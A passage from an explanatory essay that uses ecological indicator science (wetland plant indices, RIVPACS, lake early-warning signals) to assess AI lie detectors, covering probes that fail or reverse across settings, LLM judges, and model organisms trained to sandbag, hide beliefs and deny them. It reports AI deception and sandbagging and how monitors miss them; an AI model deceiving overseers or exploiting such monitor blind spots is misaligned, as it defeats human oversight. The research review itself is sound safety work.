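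Zettler and colleagues suggest several explanations. Populations may have adapted to local conditions, or a species may spread into new sediment where it has fewer competitors. Some names may also cover several species that look alike. The ragworm *Hediste diversicolor*, listed as tolerant, is probably several such species, some of which may be sensitive. Only genetic analysis can tell them apart. In AI, the term "sandbagging" may likewise cover both a plan to hide an ability and a trained habit of giving wrong answers.

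### Shifted baselines and changed slopes

Salinity is a second variable that changes what the signal means, and it can do so in two ways. Some imaginary probe scores show the difference:

| Setting | Typical honest score | Typical deceptive score | Effect of a cutoff at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 1 | 3 | Separates them correctly |
| Tense negotiation | 3 | 5 | Flags everything |
| Multiple-choice test | 3 | 1 | Flags only the honest answers |

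In the negotiation, the baseline has shifted, but deception still raises the score by two points, so the probe ranks the answers correctly and only the cutoff is wrong. In the multiple-choice test, the slope has changed, and deception now lowers the score.

Statisticians write this as

score = a + b·D + c·S + d·D·S

where D is 1 for a deceptive answer and 0 for an honest one, and S is 1 in the new setting and 0 in the old one. Deception changes the score by b in the old setting and by b + d in the new one. The shift in the baseline is c, and d is the interaction between deception and setting. Going from customer service to negotiation, c is 2 and d is 0. Going from customer service to the multiple-choice test, c is 2 and d is −4.

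The AUROC within a setting can reveal a changed slope but not a shifted baseline. On the seabed, the cockle's response to organic matter is an example of a changed slope. A shifted baseline is probably why brackish waters have scored "bad" on some indices, because few of the species that count as good signs live there, whether or not the water is polluted.

### A separate index for each lake

The most direct remedy is to calibrate the indicator separately in each setting. Fiorino, Denomme-Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Floristic Quality*, did this for coastal wetlands on North America's five Great Lakes, using plant surveys of 563 wetlands from 2011 to 2022. Their reference standard was a condition score that combined water quality and surrounding land use but excluded plant data.

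For each lake, they fitted a curve for every native plant with enough records, giving the probability of finding it at each level of condition from 0 (worst) to 10 (best). The plant's weight is

weight = x × [p(x) − p(0)]

where x is the condition at which the plant is most likely to occur and p is the probability of finding it. A plant that peaks at condition 8, with a 60% chance of occurring there and a 10% chance at the worst sites, has a weight of 8 × 0.5 = 4. Introduced species have a weight of zero. A wetland's index is the average weight of its plants multiplied by the square root of the number of weighted species.

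Fiorino and colleagues then tested for interactions. On each lake, they checked whether the slope relating the index to condition differed between the wetlands used to build the index and those they had held out. The difference was not significant on any lake. They also compared slopes between years of high and low water and among three types of wetland, since water level and wetland type affect which plants grow, and again found no significant interaction.

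The slopes may differ even when the interaction is not significant. On Lake Huron, for example, the comparison of old and new wetlands gave p = 0.08. Interactions are also hard to detect. In a simple comparison of two equally noisy settings, detecting an interaction half as large as the slope requires about eight times as many cases per setting as detecting the slope. A team should therefore report the range of interactions consistent with its data, along with the p-value.

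The comparison with older indices illustrates why local calibration is needed. Other researchers had calibrated one earlier plant index on Lake Huron, where it explained 18% of the variation in condition. It explained 15% on Lake Superior, but only 2% or 3% on each of the other three lakes. The cover of invasive plants explained 14% on Lake Superior and at most 3% elsewhere, probably because invasive plants are now common almost everywhere on the other lakes. The new index explained 15% to 52% and was the best of eight measures on every lake except Huron. The comparison somewhat favours the new index, because Fiorino and colleagues had fitted its weights to the condition score and included the calibration wetlands in the test.

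Local calibration makes scores hard to compare between settings. A wetland that scores 10 is "excellent" on Lake Erie and "poor" on Lake Huron, because wetlands are graded relative to others on the same lake. Even the best site on Lake Erie reached only 73 out of 100 on the condition score. Similarly, if an AI developer graded each setting on its own scale, a "low" deception score could just mean that the model was more honest than others in a setting where most of them lied.

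Researchers also have to decide where one setting ends and the next begins, and most boundaries are less obvious than a lake's shore. In *Informing indicator species selection by combining species associations and environmental responses*, Rissanen, Sirén and colleagues (2026) divided Finland's forests by soil type and climate zone and found that plants' responses to their environment differed between the divisions. AI researchers have no comparable classification of tasks and types of deception. They would also need labelled deceptive answers, the hardest cases to get, in every setting where they calibrate an indicator.

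### Comparing a river with what should live there

Before 1970, all of Britain's national surveys of river water quality relied on chemistry, partly because no biological score worked across the whole country. Even a nationally accepted score varied widely among unpolluted sites, depending on their physical conditions, yet such scores "set the same target for all sites" (Armitage, 2000, *The potential of RIVPACS for predicting the effects of environmental change*).

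RIVPACS, the River Invertebrate Prediction and Classification System, gives each site its own target. Davy-Bowker, Clarke and colleagues (2008), in *River Invertebrate Classification Tool*, describe the version that UK regulators adopted for European water law. It works in four steps:

1. Biologists sample invertebrates at reference sites, which are the least disturbed rivers available of each type. The model for Great Britain uses 685 such sites, sorted into 43 groups with similar animals.
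2. From physical features such as altitude, slope, width and the material of the river bed, the program calculates the probability that a new site belongs to each group.
3. It averages what lives in the groups, weighted by those probabilities, to get the expected result for the site.
4. The biologist divides the observed result by the expected one.

In symbols,

E = Σ P(group g | site features) × (average for group g)

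and the site's quality is O/E, where O is what the biologist observed. Suppose a lowland river has a 70% chance of belonging to a group that averages 30 families of invertebrates and a 30% chance of belonging to one that averages 20. Then E is 27, and if the biologist finds 18 families, O/E is 0.67. A mountain stream where the biologist finds 10 of an expected 15 has the same ratio. The two sites are equally impoverished relative to their targets, though one has almost twice as many families.

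The method depends on predicting the target from features that the damage doesn't alter. Armitage examined each feature and concluded that pesticides and metals would change essentially none of them, and that mild organic pollution would change them very little. If pollution did change them, the program would predict a lower value for a polluted river, and the ratio would understate the damage. *Report on New GIS based RIVPACS RICT predictive model M44* (2018) notes that some other pressures do alter the features used for prediction. Reduced flow, for example, makes a river narrower, shallower and siltier.

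The targets also depend on the reference sites being in good condition. Davy-Bowker and colleagues removed 42 of the original 835 sites because they were unduly affected by human activity or had sampling problems. The model explains 56% of the variation in the number of families among the reference sites, so an undisturbed river can easily miss its target because of natural variation.

An AI team could build a similar target from honest answers by estimating their usual score in each setting and subtracting it from the observed score. Subtraction is safer than division because probe scores can be zero or negative. In the imaginary example, honest answers would then score 0 and deceptive ones 2 in both customer service and negotiation, so one cutoff would work for both. Apollo Research instead uses the same target for its probe in every setting, with a cutoff based on ordinary chat.

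This doesn't require any deceptive answers from the new setting, but it corrects only a shifted baseline. In the multiple-choice test, subtraction would put honest answers at 0 and deceptive ones at −2, so the probe would still rank them backwards.

The team can borrow two further precautions from RIVPACS. First, it should predict the target from features that deception can't change, such as the task and the user's request. If it used the answer's length or hedging, a deceptive answer could change its own target. Second, RIVPACS flags sites that resemble none of the reference groups, and an AI monitor could likewise flag unfamiliar tasks. AI researchers do not appear to have built such a system for deception scores.

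### Lie detectors on new kinds of lies

Hopkins and colleagues measured how much accuracy lie detectors lose in new settings. They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings. In some settings, a model contradicted facts it had stated earlier. In others, it agreed with a mistaken user, pretended to be bad at chess to avoid being shut down, or gave a false account of how it had reached an answer.

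Their detectors were Gemma 3 models fine-tuned to read a transcript and predict a single letter, for lie or truth, rather than probes. On the types of lie in the training data, fine-tuning raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types, the AUROC levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and combining more data sets did not help the detectors generalise.

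Surface similarity between tasks was a better predictor of which detectors would transfer than the researchers' categories were. Detectors trained on a task where models denied an ability transferred well to deliberate underperformance at chess, probably because both involve claims of inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. This suggests defining the boundaries between settings by looking at the form of the conversation before the psychology of the lie.

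Unstable labels may explain part of the gap. When a judge model reviewed one category, in which models defended their own earlier answers, 46% of the labels proved unstable. But the detectors reached 0.95 on the types they had trained on, so something in the transcripts predicted the labels within each of those types, though it differed from one type to another.

### Probes that rank lies below honest answers

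A linear probe used to detect lies can reverse in a new setting, so that it labels lies as honest and honest answers as lies. This is worse than doing no better than chance, which would only make the probe useless there.

EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, entered a 19-team lie-detection contest called Aletheia's Quest in July 2026. Its researchers trained more than ten probes, most of which scored encouragingly on the development data but dropped towards chance or below on the contest's hidden data. After the contest, they ran the five probes they still had on a wider collection of tests, with 6,168 examples from 28 sources. Every probe did very well on some tests but was significantly reversed on at least one.

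With so many tests, some reversals could be luck. If the researchers didn't correct for the number of tests, a probe that performed at chance on all 28 sources would show at least one "significant" reversal about half the time. Five such probes would all show at least one only about 3% of the time if their results were independent, which they probably weren't.

The small-model test that reused Apollo Research's data produced reversals too large to explain this way. It covered five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and three data sets: role-play, insider trading and sandbagging. For each model, the experimenter trained a probe on each data set and tested it on the other two, for a total of 30 tests. The average AUROC was 0.88 to 0.91 on held-out examples from the data set a probe was trained on, and 0.468 on the other two.

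Probes trained on role-play did worst on sandbagging:

| Model | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.157 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.186 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.205 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.221 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.273 |

The standard errors were below 0.02. The 25 results other than these five average about 0.52, so the poor transfer is not confined to one pair of data sets. Format may be part of the reason, since the role-play data are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging data are multiple-choice answers, but the test can't separate format from other causes. It also doesn't show how the probes would perform on the small models' own lies, or how Apollo's original probe would transfer.

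Multiplying every score by −1 would turn an AUROC of 0.157 into 0.843. The reversed probe therefore still separates the two classes well, but a user needs labelled examples from the new setting to know that the sign has changed. Reversing the scores in every setting would make the probe fail where it already works.

An indicator that works on one model can also fail on another. On one of the contest's two data sets, a baseline probe method had an AUROC of 0.95 on Qwen, 0.81 on Gemma and 0.48 on Nemotron. Validating the method on Qwen would not have revealed that it was no better than chance on Nemotron.

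### Specialised probes or a larger judge

If one probe can't cover every kind of deception, a team could use several. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*. They used Apollo's method of contrasting honest and deceptive instructions, but wrote a separate pair of instructions for each of 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. They tested the probes on ten data sets.

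The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, with results ranging from 0.374 to 0.984. Choosing the best specialised probe for each data set raised the average to 0.797, a gain of 0.108. A later version of the paper, *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All*, reports that a single improved probe for all types gained only 0.032.

The larger gain is partly an artefact, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each data set by its score on that same data set. On one set, which has only 27 honest and 27 deceptive answers, a useless probe's AUROC would vary by about 0.08 from sample to sample, and the best of 16 independent useless probes would typically score about 0.64. The real probes overlap a lot, so luck raised their best score by less. The later version calls the comparison an "oracle analysis" and adds experiments on synthetic data, which suggest that a team could achieve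 the gain if it knew the type of deception in advance.

Even the best matches were sometimes weak, with an AUROC of 0.657 on sandbagging and 0.697 on one set of lies under pressure. Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes directly on part of each data set, and for nine of the ten sets these probes had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on the remaining data. Local calibration clearly raises the score, but such probes may rely on features of the data set unrelated to deception.

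A team usually doesn't know in advance which type of deception will occur, so its monitor would have to run all the probes. If each of 16 independent probes flags 1% of honest answers, together they flag about 15%. Natarajan and colleagues found that many of their probes gave similar scores, and the deception probes fell into four clusters. Running one probe from each cluster would flag about 4% of honest answers in total if the four were independent. To keep the total at 1%, the team would have to raise each probe's cutoff and miss more lies.

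The main alternative is a large general-purpose model that reads the transcript and judges whether it contains a lie. Because it needs no training on particular types of lie, it avoids a bias toward the types in a training set. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts, far higher than their trained detectors scored on new types of lie. Smaller models were near chance, and performance generally, but not always, improved with size. Models were also better at judging a transcript presented as another AI's than at answering "Did you lie?"

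These figures probably overstate the large model's performance. A language-model judge produced the labels, so the large model may make the same errors as the judge. Some transcripts also contained an explicit instruction to lie, which any careful reader would notice.

The accuracy of prompted judges also depends on the setting. The contest's baseline judge, a much smaller model, had an average AUROC of 0.96 on one data set and 0.56 on the other. EleutherAI raised the second figure to 0.88 by breaking the judge's task into steps, such as having the judge answer the question before seeing the suspect's reply. But EleutherAI reached 0.88 over weeks of submissions scored on the same data, so it is not an independent result.

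An EleutherAI experiment also helps explain where judges can detect lies. It used 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, all paired with the reply "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." The reply was a lie for the questions Gemma could answer. Although the replies were identical, three judges distinguished the lies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the judge itself could answer the question was an even better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82.

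The judges were apparently using their own knowledge to estimate what Gemma knew. This works for facts that most models learn from the same sources. When a model denied something about itself and there was no outside fact to check, the judges did no better than chance. A large judge may therefore generalise well across lies about the world but still fail to detect lies about a model's own goals, which a safety team may care about more.

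The evidence supports using a capable judge when the type of lie is unknown and the truth can be checked, and using a probe only in settings where someone has validated it. EleutherAI's final entry took a similar approach, using one linear probe only when the transcript involved software tools and the judge had found no factual claim to check.

### What an average over settings leaves out

Studies usually average results across settings, which can hide both failures and reversals. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 in one setting and 0.05 in another averages 0.50, the same as a probe that performs at chance in both.

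A developer about to use a detector somewhere new needs to know how it might perform there. Suppose a study covers ten settings, with an average AUROC of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.08 between settings. For k settings with average m and standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval for the average is

m ± t × s / √k

and the 95% prediction interval for one new setting is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

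where t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and is 2.26 for ten settings. The confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 0.86, and the prediction interval from 0.61 to 0.99. The new setting could turn out to be nearly perfect or not much better than guessing. If the developer needs an AUROC of at least 0.75, the chance of falling short is about 28%, even though the average is comfortably above that level.

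Testing more settings pins down the average but hardly narrows the range for a new one:

| Settings tested | Interval for the average | Interval for one new setting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 to 0.90 | 0.56 to 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.74 to 0.86 | 0.61 to 0.99 |
| 30 | 0.77 to 0.83 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.78 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.96 |

*The average is 0.80 and the standard deviation 0.08 throughout. The upper limit in the first row is cut off at 1.*

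Some of the spread between settings is noise from small test sets. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.05, the real standard deviation between settings is √(0.08² − 0.05²), or about 0.06. The interval for the true AUROC in a new setting then narrows to roughly 0.65 to 0.95.

Across the ten data sets of Natarajan and colleagues, the standard probe's results had a standard deviation of 0.165 and a prediction interval from about 0.30 to the maximum of 1. The specialised probes had a standard deviation of 0.095 and an interval from about 0.57 to 1. A developer may benefit more from the higher lower limit than from the higher average, though choosing each probe on its own test data probably made the spread look smaller than it is. Both intervals reach the maximum because the formula assumes a bell curve, which fits poorly near 1. It would be better to calculate the intervals on a log-odds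 scale and convert them back.

The formula also assumes that the new setting is drawn at random from the same population as the tested ones. Five of the ten data sets come from the MASK benchmark and share much of its design, so the ten amount to fewer than ten independent settings. None of them involves an agent carrying out a long task with software tools, so a developer who wants to monitor such an agent can't rely on the interval.

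## Whether success on constructed cases carries over to natural ones

In almost every deception test so far, researchers instructed or trained the model to lie. They know more about these lies than about ones they come across by chance, but a useful detector has to work on lies that nobody arranged. Ecologists have had the same problem with early-warning signals, statistical patterns that should appear when an ecosystem is close to a sudden shift. The signals did well in simulations and a few experiments, but poorly in a large test on real lakes.

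### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

A shallow lake can be clear and full of water plants, or murky and full of algae. As phosphorus builds up, a clear lake may look much the same for years and then suddenly turn murky, and removing the extra phosphorus may not make it clear again. Ecologists call the shift a critical transition if a gradual change in conditions has pushed the lake past a tipping point, beyond which its clear state is no longer stable.

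Far from the tipping point, a lake recovers quickly from small disturbances. Closer to it, the forces that restore the lake weaken and recovery takes longer, which ecologists call critical slowing down. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, explain how to look for this in monitoring data. In the simplest model,

z(t + 1) = α·z(t) + ε(t)

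where z is the lake's distance from its usual state, α is the share of that distance left after one time step, and ε is a new random disturbance with variance σ². The correlation between successive measurements is then α, and the variance of z is

σ² / (1 − α²)

If α is 0.5, half of any disturbance is gone after one step, and the variance is 1.3σ². If α rises to 0.9, losing half takes between six and seven steps, and the variance is 5.3σ², although the disturbances are no larger. So both the variance and the correlation should rise as the tipping point approaches.

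To check, an ecologist calculates both within a window that moves forward through the record, often half the record's length. Ecologists usually measure the trend with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is positive when later values tend to be higher and reaches 1 when every value exceeds the one before.

### Simulations and experiments

Dakos and colleagues demonstrated the methods on a simulated food resource under slowly increasing grazing. They had written the equations, so they knew exactly where the tipping point was, whereas in field data its location and even its nature are uncertain. The signals have generally done well in simulations of this kind.

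In the most impressive experiment, Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually increased the pressure from fish-eating fish in a Wisconsin lake until the food web shifted. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reports that the variance and autocorrelation of the water-quality and plankton data rose as the lake neared the shift. The lake was a real ecosystem exposed to natural weather, but it was only one lake, and the experimenters created the slow, steady increase in pressure that the theory requires.

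The warning was less useful in a laboratory experiment. *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment* reports that population size became more variable than in the control populations about one generation before collapse. Changes in the animals' behaviour appeared about twice as far in advance. Variability was also only one of three early-warning indicators that the experimenters tried.

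### Nine real lakes

O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested the signals on long-term plankton records from nine lakes around the world. To set a reference standard for which lakes had undergone a critical transition, they checked each lake's plant plankton and animal plankton for a sudden break over time, a matching break when plotted against temperature and nutrients, and two distinct levels of abundance. They also looked for signs that the lake could be in either state under the same conditions.

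Only four of the 18 plankton communities met the criteria. Several others had changed abruptly for other reasons. O'Brien and colleagues then cut off the records before each transition and tested whether the signals could distinguish the 44 series that were approaching a transition from the 242 that were not.

| Method | Correct on monthly data | Correct on yearly data |
|---|---|---|
| Several series combined, expanding window | 59% (38% to 77%) | 71% (47% to 87%) |
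| Single series, expanding window | 57% (37% to 75%) | 67% (45% to 84%) |
| Single series, moving window | Not clearly different from 50% | 29% (14% to 51%) |
| EWSNet, a machine-learning model | About 41% | About 41% |

*The ranges are 95% credible intervals. An expanding window keeps all the earlier data as it moves forward.*

Every interval in the table includes 50%, the rate expected from guessing. EWSNet, which was trained on simulated transitions, shows that a high hit rate can be of little use when false alarms are also common. One version detected 92% of the monthly series that were heading for a transition, but it also raised false alarms on 80% of those that were not. At those rates, about 17% of its warnings would be correct, which is only slightly higher than the 15% of all the series that were heading for a transition. Another version raised far fewer false alarms but detected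 only 12% of the transitions.

O'Brien and colleagues favoured the signals in one way, by choosing the method of removing trends and seasons that gave the best predictions for the lakes with transitions. The test was hard on the signals in other ways. The researchers did not adapt EWSNet to each lake, although its developers recommend doing so, and the records were short, with a median of 17 years. The 44 series also come from so few communities that they amount to far fewer than 44 independent cases, and the researchers called their classification of the lakes a "best guess". The results give a manager little reason to rely on the signals, though given these limits they don't prove that the signals never work in lakes.

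### False alarms from an ordinary trend

Random noise around a smooth curve of growth or decay can cause a false alarm. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, simulated 12 such curves, none of which could produce a critical transition, and added two kinds of random noise. Variability and autocorrelation both rose in 11 of the 24 combinations in their tables (the text gives 22).

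Their quadratic growth curve shows how this happens. It climbs from 0 to 1 over 10,000 steps, with noise of standard deviation 0.01. In an early window of 500 steps the curve is almost flat, so the standard deviation is about 0.01 and successive points are nearly uncorrelated. In the last window the curve climbs by about 0.1. That climb alone raises the standard deviation to about 0.03 and the autocorrelation to about 0.9, though the system's stability has not changed.

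Subtracting the trend before the analysis removed all of the false signals. It also removed an apparent warning from the record of global surface temperature. Jäger and Füllsack concluded that researchers must always subtract the trend, but they left open whether doing so could also remove genuine signals. The lake study removed trends, so its poor results must have other causes as well.

### Testing only the systems that collapsed

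Many early tests of the signals used historical records chosen because they ended in a collapse. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows that choosing records this way can create a warning signal where there was none. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse the chance of seeing the evidence if someone is innocent with the chance that they are innocent given the evidence.

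One study simulated 1,000 populations that die out if they fall below a critical size, and kept conditions constant so that none approached a tipping point. Over a long run, 266 collapsed by chance. Before collapsing, these populations were more likely than the simulations as a whole to show a rising trend in variance and autocorrelation.

This happens because a stable population always tends to return to its usual size. To reach the critical size it needs a quick run of losses, which looks like high variance and high autocorrelation. All 266 populations did collapse, but Boettiger and Hastings argue that this does not make the warning right, because at the time of the forecast each was still much more likely to recover. A manager who acted on such signals would usually be acting on a healthy population.

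The researchers did better with an alternative method, which fitted a mathematical model of an approaching tipping point to each of the 266 records. None gave a false signal. They do not claim that this method is immune to the problem, and they recommend running experiments with many replicates and keeping every case, whatever its outcome.

AI researchers could easily make the same mistake with real incidents. Suppose a company collects conversations in which its model was caught deceiving someone, and finds high probe scores in most of them. Without a sample of ordinary conversations, the company doesn't know how often the probe scores high when the model isn't deceiving anyone. The lies that people catch may also be the clumsy, explicit ones that are easiest for a probe to detect.

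### The defenders' reply

Supporters of early-warning signals answer that the theory never promised a warning before every kind of shift. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes distinguish four causes:

| Cause of the shift | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|
| Conditions change gradually until the current state is no longer stable | Variance and autocorrelation usually rise |
| Random fluctuations carry a stable system over the edge | No real signal, though growing fluctuations can imitate one |
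| Conditions change faster than the system can follow | No signal |
| A single large shock, such as a heatwave that bleaches a coral reef | No signal |

On this view, a failure to predict the collapse of a coral reef is no evidence against the theory, because most reefs collapse after shocks. The reply is correct, but it defends the theory better than it defends the practical use of the signals. To use them, a manager would have to know in advance which kind of shift was coming, and the review calls it a fundamental challenge to distinguish the first two from monitoring data alone. Shallow lakes are also the ecosystems for which the theory should work best. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* points out that people who analyse simulations already know the outcome, while a manager has to anticipate it.

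Even the first kind of shift can come without warning. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found fairly simple ecological models in which the most common warning signals do not appear before a collapse. The slowing affects only certain combinations of the variables, so an ecologist who measures the wrong variable may miss it. They add that ecologists often learn enough to choose the right variable only after the collapse. In some other models, variance falls as the tipping point approaches.

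### Whether earlier model organisms were lying

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute ran a similar test of lie detectors. They took methods that work on prompted lies, which a model tells because its instructions encourage it to, and tried them on trained lies, which researchers build into the model through further training. Both kinds are constructed, but trained lies are closer to the main worry, which is that a model will pick up a hidden aim in training and conceal it.

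Cooney and colleagues first asked whether existing model organisms lie at all. A model trained to call the sky green might sincerely believe that it is green, or might have learned the reply as a reflex. In seven families of published model organisms, they found only limited evidence that the models held the beliefs that would make their false statements lies. For three of the families, the creators had checked only that the model behaved as intended. One of those teams had acknowledged that its sandbagging models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

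The best evidence came from models that assume the user is male, or female, but deny knowing the user's gender. A model that really holds such a belief should act on it in unfamiliar tasks. But when Cooney and colleagues tested this, the original version of the model that was supposed to believe the user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

Many of the older organisms also started from Llama 3.3 70B, which seems to report its own behaviour unreliably. When asked about four hidden behaviours that nobody had trained into it, it wrongly reported having each one in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two newer Qwen models. If a model's self-reports are this unreliable, a false denial may be a mistake rather than a lie. A detector that doesn't flag the denial may then be right, and one that does may be responding to something else.

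### Thirteen models with visible beliefs

Cooney and colleagues therefore built new organisms from two Qwen models that write out their reasoning. There were seven hidden behaviours, including inventing citations on AI safety, making deliberate mistakes on maths questions in English, and assuming a particular gender for the user. One behaviour did not produce consistent lies in one of the two models, which left 13 organisms. The procedure was roughly this:

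1. Write instructions that describe the hidden behaviour. They tell the model to reason about it openly in its chain of thought and to deny it in its answers.
2. Generate about 2,000 questions, some that should trigger the behaviour and some that should not, and mix in ordinary trivia.
3. Collect the model's responses under these instructions and have another model make small corrections.
4. Train the model on the corrected responses without the instructions, so that it behaves this way unprompted.

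To verify the beliefs, Cooney and colleagues removed any response in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. The reasoning might still be a learned script, so they also tested two of the behaviours on unfamiliar tasks. They asked one model to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, which required choosing a masculine or feminine ending. It reasoned that the user was female and chose "allée". When asked directly, it reasoned that it knew the user's gender and should deny knowing it, then did so. Among the gender models, the older Qwen model acted on the belief in 60% of such tasks and the newer one in 78%. Even a model that fully held the belief would not reach 100%, because many of the tasks allow an answer that doesn't depend on gender.

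### Four detectors on 31 models

One of the four detectors was GPT-5.5 Pro, used as a judge. It read the whole conversation, including the chain of thought, and rated its confidence that the model had lied. Another was a version of Apollo Research's probe.

The new Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations at the word "yes" or "no" after the model is asked whether it lied in its last message. Its training examples include lies followed by a confession and lies followed by a denial.

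The unrelated-questions classifier tests for lies without reading activations. After a possible lie, the model gets 50 yes-or-no questions about other things, and the classifier checks the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for a pattern associated with lying.

For prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues used about 5,000 answers to trivia questions. The model gave half of them under one of 64 prompts that encouraged honesty, and half under one of 64 that encouraged lying. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

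This is encouraging, because it suggests that lies do not automatically become harder to detect as models improve. But the trend is loose, since the Did-You-Lie probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 on GLM-4.7 and only 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the test. The judge's trend may also simply reflect how much text it had to read. The judge scored only 0.53 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemma 3 models, which do not write out their reasoning and so produced much less text.

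On the trained lies, all the detectors that read activations or output probabilities did much worse:

| Detector | Prompted lies, median | Prompted lies, the two Qwen models | Trained lies, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.95 and 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.93 and 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.76 and 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Chain-of-thought judge | not stated | 0.97 and 0.95 | 0.82 |

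*Balanced accuracy, where 0.50 is guessing. The middle column is for the unmodified Qwen models.*

The middle column is probably the fairer starting point, since it covers the models the organisms came from. Measured from there, the drop is larger for the Did-You-Lie probe and smaller for the unrelated questions. The Did-You-Lie probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to 0.75, less than its balanced accuracy did, so part of its problem was a misplaced threshold.

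The judge's 0.82 is partly an artefact. Cooney and colleagues had trained the models to write their secret into the chain of thought, and their check for beliefs removed responses in which the secret did not appear. As with the collapsed populations, the way cases entered the test favoured the signal. A model that picked up a hidden aim by itself might never write it down, and the test does not show how often the judge would catch such a model.

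### What caused the drop

The obvious explanation is that training a lie into a model hides it from detectors. To test this, Cooney and colleagues ran a control experiment in which they gave an unmodified Qwen model the gender instructions as a prompt, so that it told the same kind of lie without the extra training.

On the prompted version, the Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still had a balanced accuracy of about 0.50, so training alone can't explain their failure. They probably don't work on this kind of lie, in which a model denies knowing something. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so the training does seem to have hurt it. The control covers only one of the hidden behaviours and one base model, but it is a good reason not to attribute the whole drop to the difference between prompted and trained lies.

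Newer probes have done much better on some of the same organisms. In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes that combine activations from many layers and many words and were trained on a far larger and more varied set of lies. The best AUROC for distinguishing a model's true hidden goal from other goals was 0.997. When two organisms gave the same denial, one falsely and one truthfully, a probe flagged 94% of the false denials and 3% of the true ones. The June results therefore show the limits of particular detectors and do not show that trained lies are undetectable.

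Neither study settles whether its results would hold for natural lies. Cooney and colleagues point out that their organisms learned from responses to written instructions, and so probably still resemble models following instructions. A model that became deceptive at some other stage of training might represent its lies quite differently.

One result suggests that success on constructed cases does not always carry over to natural ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares deceptive answers that a model gave with and without an added instruction. Detectors separated the instructed deception from truthful answers with an AUROC of 0.90 to 1.00. On spontaneous deception, detectors trained on the model's own answers scored 0.61 for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.72 for a 70-billion-parameter one, while detectors trained on other text scored 0.54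 and 0.53 respectively. One explanation is that the detectors had mostly learned to recognise the effect of the instruction.

### Censored models as natural cases

Some publicly available models give false answers that safety researchers did not train them to give. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models whose developers trained them to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. These models often refuse to answer or make false claims, but sometimes answer correctly.

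To build the test, they generated 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately, using 90 in the final test. They took the correct answers from GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model, and kept only facts that it gave in at least three of 20 attempts and that another model confirmed. This left more than 1,500 facts.

There is good evidence that the models had learned many of these facts. Over ten attempts at each question, a smaller Qwen model's answers contained 26% of them. After further training on general examples of honesty, its answers contained 73%. That training included nothing about the censored topics, so the model must have learned the facts earlier.

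The best lie detector Casademunt and colleagues tested was simple. They showed a model its own answer as if another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking GPT-4.1-mini. Asking the model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate was less reliable, and the smaller model answered yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. Linear probes trained on unrelated statements did about as well as the first method on the smaller model and worse on the larger one.

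These are natural cases in the sense that matters most, because the behaviour came from a developer's ordinary training and not from an experiment. But as tests of a lie detector they have three weaknesses:

- The labels record whether an answer was false, and do not establish that the model knew better on that occasion. An honest model that was simply ignorant would get the same label.
- The lies concern public facts, which a judge can check, and not the model's own goals.
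- Answers with mixed results on accuracy were left out, which makes the remaining ones easier to classify.

Censorship may also be more like an opossum playing dead than a poker player bluffing. A model could have learned to recite an official account whenever a topic comes up, without aiming to make the user believe it.

A team could fix the first weakness by keeping only questions for which the same model states the fact once it is no longer under pressure to hide it. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept this kind of evidence that a model believes something, and report that their probes also detect lies by censored models on political topics. However, they put those models under pressure to lie, so the cases are again partly constructed. The team should also add honest mistakes on uncensored subjects, to test whether the detector can tell a lie from ignorance.

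### Agents' reports on their own work

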